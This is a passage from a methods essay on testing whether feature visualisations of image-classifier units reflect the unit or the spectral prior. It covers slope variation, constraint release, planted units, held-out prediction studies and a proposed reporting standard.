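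The transferability scores for MACO are a partial test of this kind, because they measure whether other classifiers assign an image to the intended category out of the thousand in ImageNet, which include more than a hundred dog breeds. The scores can't be used for hidden units, which have no counterparts in other classifiers.

### Changing the spectrum

If part of a visualisation comes from the unit, it should remain when the prior changes. A researcher can test this by repeating the search with magnitudes of $1/f^{\alpha}$ for several slopes $\alpha$, or with magnitudes averaged over a different image collection, such as street scenes or drawings. Features that appear with only one spectrum may come from the prior.

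For both spot detectors, the best image at every slope is a bright point with a halo. The halo's brightness falls off as $1/d^{\,2-\alpha}$ with distance $d$ from the centre, so it changes with the slope, and the researcher would rightly attribute it to the prior. But the bright point remains for both detectors, so this check still can't tell them apart.

The difference between the detectors is visible in their activations but not in the pictures. The table gives each detector's activation on its best 256-pixel image, as a percentage of its activation at slope 1. All the images have the same average brightness and total contrast energy.

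| Slope $\alpha$ | Narrow detector (2 pixels) | Wide detector (20 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 63% | 148% |

The wide detector responds most strongly to a steeper spectrum, as we would expect of a unit that detects coarse detail. Plotting activation against slope therefore recovers some of the information that a magnitude constraint removes, though it requires a few extra runs.

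Keeping only the features that persist across slopes can also discard features the unit responds to. Fine fur texture may appear at shallow slopes and disappear at steep ones even if the unit depends on it. When a feature appears at only some slopes, the researcher should check whether the unit's activation changes with it.

A feature may also persist because another prior stayed the same. Random shifts and crops favour some frequencies, so the shifts and crops need to vary too. For the same unit and parametrisation, *Feature Accentuation* found that including smaller crops made the altered details sharper, while using only small crops filled the image with tiny hallucinations.

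### Releasing the constraint

Another way to find out what a prior is holding in place is to remove it partway through. The researcher finishes a MACO run, frees the magnitudes, and continues the search while keeping the total energy fixed. To do this gradually, the researcher can maximise

$$a(x)-\mu\sum_{u,v}\big(M(u,v)-r(u,v)\big)^2$$

and reduce $\mu$ to zero in stages, saving the image, its spectrum and its activation at each stage.

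This works well for the spot detectors. The phases stay the same, the magnitudes change to match those of the weights, and the two identical points become two bumps of the correct widths. The activation rises by 34% for the narrow detector and 66% for the wide one. It would rise about 175-fold for the detector of regular stripes described earlier. The size of the rise therefore measures how badly the prior's spectrum suits the unit.

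The energy limit is essential for the stripe detector because the unit doesn't respond to the clouds in its MACO image, so the gradient never removes them. The clouds fade only if the researcher rescales the image to that limit after each step, so that the growing stripes take up the available energy.

In a deep network, the image may keep its recognisable content after the release, which would suggest that it is close to a genuine peak, though perhaps only a local one. In the earlier example of a unit that responds equally to coarse and fine stripes, a search that the prior has led to the coarse stripes will stay there after the prior is removed. Repeating the release from several starting images, including some with random phases, can reveal other peaks. An image can also keep its content because the second run was too short.

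The opposite result, an image that dissolves into speckle, is also ambiguous. The unit may rely on the speckle, or the speckle may be a checkerboard from strided convolution that adds little to the activation. The researcher should report how much the activation rose, then add the speckle to photographs to see whether it raises the activation by a similar amount.

*Feature Accentuation* offers a model for the gradual version, although it varied the penalty on an early layer's activations rather than the spectral prior. The researchers altered 50 photographs using penalty strengths from a millionth to a million. Below a certain range of strengths, the penalty had no visible effect, and above it, the photograph didn't visibly change. The range differed between two networks but was similar across images. A study that tried only one or two strengths could easily miss this range.

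MACO's ablation did not release the constraint, because it kept the magnitudes fixed throughout.

### Starting from a photograph

A search that starts from a photograph doesn't have to create a natural image, so it isolates the unit's influence better than a search from noise does. This holds only if the researcher examines what the search changed in the photograph as well as the finished image.

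*Feature Accentuation* compares three parametrisations on photographs, using the same network. Optimising the pixels directly tended to produce adversarial noise. The Fourier method and MACO, which here kept the photograph's own magnitudes, both produced visible and meaningful changes. Starting from a photograph was therefore not enough to make the changes readable, and the spectral prior made a large difference. The comparison relies on a small number of images judged by eye, and it can't establish whether the noise or the readable changes better represent what the unit detects.

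With fixed magnitudes, even the difference image inherits the photograph's spectrum. If the search shifts the phase of a wave with magnitude $M$ by an angle $\delta$, the change has magnitude

$$\big|M e^{i(\varphi+\delta)}-M e^{i\varphi}\big|=2M\left|\sin\frac{\delta}{2}\right|$$

The search can therefore change a wave by at most twice its original strength. If a photograph has little fine detail, the search can add very little more, however strongly the unit responds to such detail.

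### Units with a known answer

All these checks are easier to interpret when the researcher already knows what the unit detects. One way to ensure this is to set a channel's weights by hand so that it responds to, say, stripes of a chosen width. Viewers who don't know the design then look at the visualisation and try to describe the pattern the channel responds to.

The best tests use pairs of units that differ in one property a spectral prior might hide, such as scale, sharpness, regularity or red-green contrast. If viewers can't tell the two units' visualisations apart, the method hides that property. If they can, the method can show it in a simple unit, though a deep unit may still be harder. A researcher can make the test too easy by planting only soft, blotchy patterns that already suit the prior.

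Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, came close to this with directions in ResNet50. Researchers often find a direction for a concept such as "car" by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's activations for images with and without cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected car-free images that the probe had wrongly labelled as containing cars, and trained a second probe to pick out these false alarms. The second probe's direction can't have come from examples of cars, because its training images contained none.

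1. Averaged over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the false-alarm probes 74%, where guessing would give 50%.
2. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical.
3. For "car", visualisations of both directions showed vegetation and stretches of road.
4. When the researchers subtracted the shared component from the ordinary direction, the vegetation and road became much less prominent.

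The researchers made these visualisations with the method of Olah and colleagues, so a spectral prior did not prevent the images from revealing an unwanted association. That counts against the view that images made with such priors show people only what they hope to see. But the researchers knew only what the second direction had not been trained on, and never specified what it should detect. Vegetation and road are also common in photographs, so a natural spectrum should suit them. We can infer little from this result about a unit that detects something unnatural, such as a fine regular pattern.

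Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky and hence an outdoor scene. They found this by mapping the probes' responses across real photographs, and report that other visualisation methods do not easily reveal it.

Yona and Greenfeld's artificial tasks also provide known answers to check against. They added simple shapes to images of digits, then trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Because both networks saw the same training images, a faithful visualisation should show shapes for the first and digits for the second. If it showed a mixture for both, the method would be reflecting the training images rather than what each network had learned to use. The original experiment tested only saliency maps.

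### Predicting responses to held-out photographs

The most direct test of usefulness is whether viewers can predict the unit's response to photographs that played no part in making, selecting or tuning the visualisations. To isolate the prior's effect, a researcher needs to compare three groups of viewers, who see visualisations made with the prior, visualisations made without it, or no visualisations. None of the occlusion studies had a group who saw visualisations made without a prior.

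A further group should see visualisations of the wrong unit. If this group does as well as the group that sees the right unit's visualisations, the images may have helped only by making the task clearer or by encouraging people to look for a prominent object.

*Feature Accentuation* reports a prediction test designed to prevent simple matching. For each of 50 units in GoogLeNet, the researchers chose a patch of a photograph that strongly excited the unit but differed from the patch that excited it most. Participants then chose between two further patches. The network's layer responded to both much as it did to the first, but only one excited the unit. With about 100 people in each group, accuracy was 50.3% (chance) without an explanation and only about eight points higher with the altered photographs. For 17 of the 50 units, the group without an explanation did best or tied for best. An average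 benefit can therefore hide many units for which the images don't help, so researchers should also report results for individual units.

Detecting such small effects requires large samples. An experiment needs about 1,400 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 70% at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is about eleven times as many as the VITAL occlusion study probably had per method for hidden neurons.

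Researchers also have to choose settings on one set of units and test people on another, because of the selection that Crook described. If they test people on the units they used to adjust the method, the result will overstate how well the method works.

### Showing the images to real neurons

Neuroscientists can test synthesised images on real neurons, outside the network that produced the images. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons in mouse visual cortex and trained a network to predict the neurons' responses to images. They then used the network to synthesise, for each neuron, an image that it predicted would excite that neuron most. When they showed these images to the same mice, the images excited the neurons more than control images did.

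An experiment like this isolates errors in the model. A pattern that excites the artificial copy of a neuron but not the neuron itself is an error, and a prior that removes it improves the image. To measure the improvement, the experimenter would have to show each neuron images made with and without the prior.

The result doesn't carry over directly to artificial units. Here researchers want to explain the network itself, so if speckle excites a unit, that response is part of what they need to explain. Success with biological neurons could show that a prior removes patterns those neurons ignore, but an artificial unit may respond to the same patterns.

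### A minimal reporting standard

A study that uses a spectral prior to explain what a unit detects should report at least the following.

1. **The full recipe.** This includes the frequency weights or fixed magnitudes and their source, the augmentations and their ranges, the optimiser, the number of steps, the pixel limits and any mask. The study should also say how the researchers chose the settings and on which units.
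2. **Several unselected images for each unit.** They should come from different random starts, with versions before masking, and with their activations compared to those of photographs.
3. **The two-by-two comparison.** The target unit and a random unit, each with and without the prior, need separate scores for naturalness and for identification among similar units.
4. **At least three spectra and one release.** The activations matter as much as the pictures, and all the images should have the same total energy.
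5. **One pair of planted units.** They should differ in the property that the prior is most likely to hide.
6. **Predictions on held-out photographs.** The study should report accuracy and confidence for each unit, with control groups who see no images or those of the wrong unit.

The first, second and fourth checks need no participants, and neither does the naturalness half of the third, so even a small study could include them.
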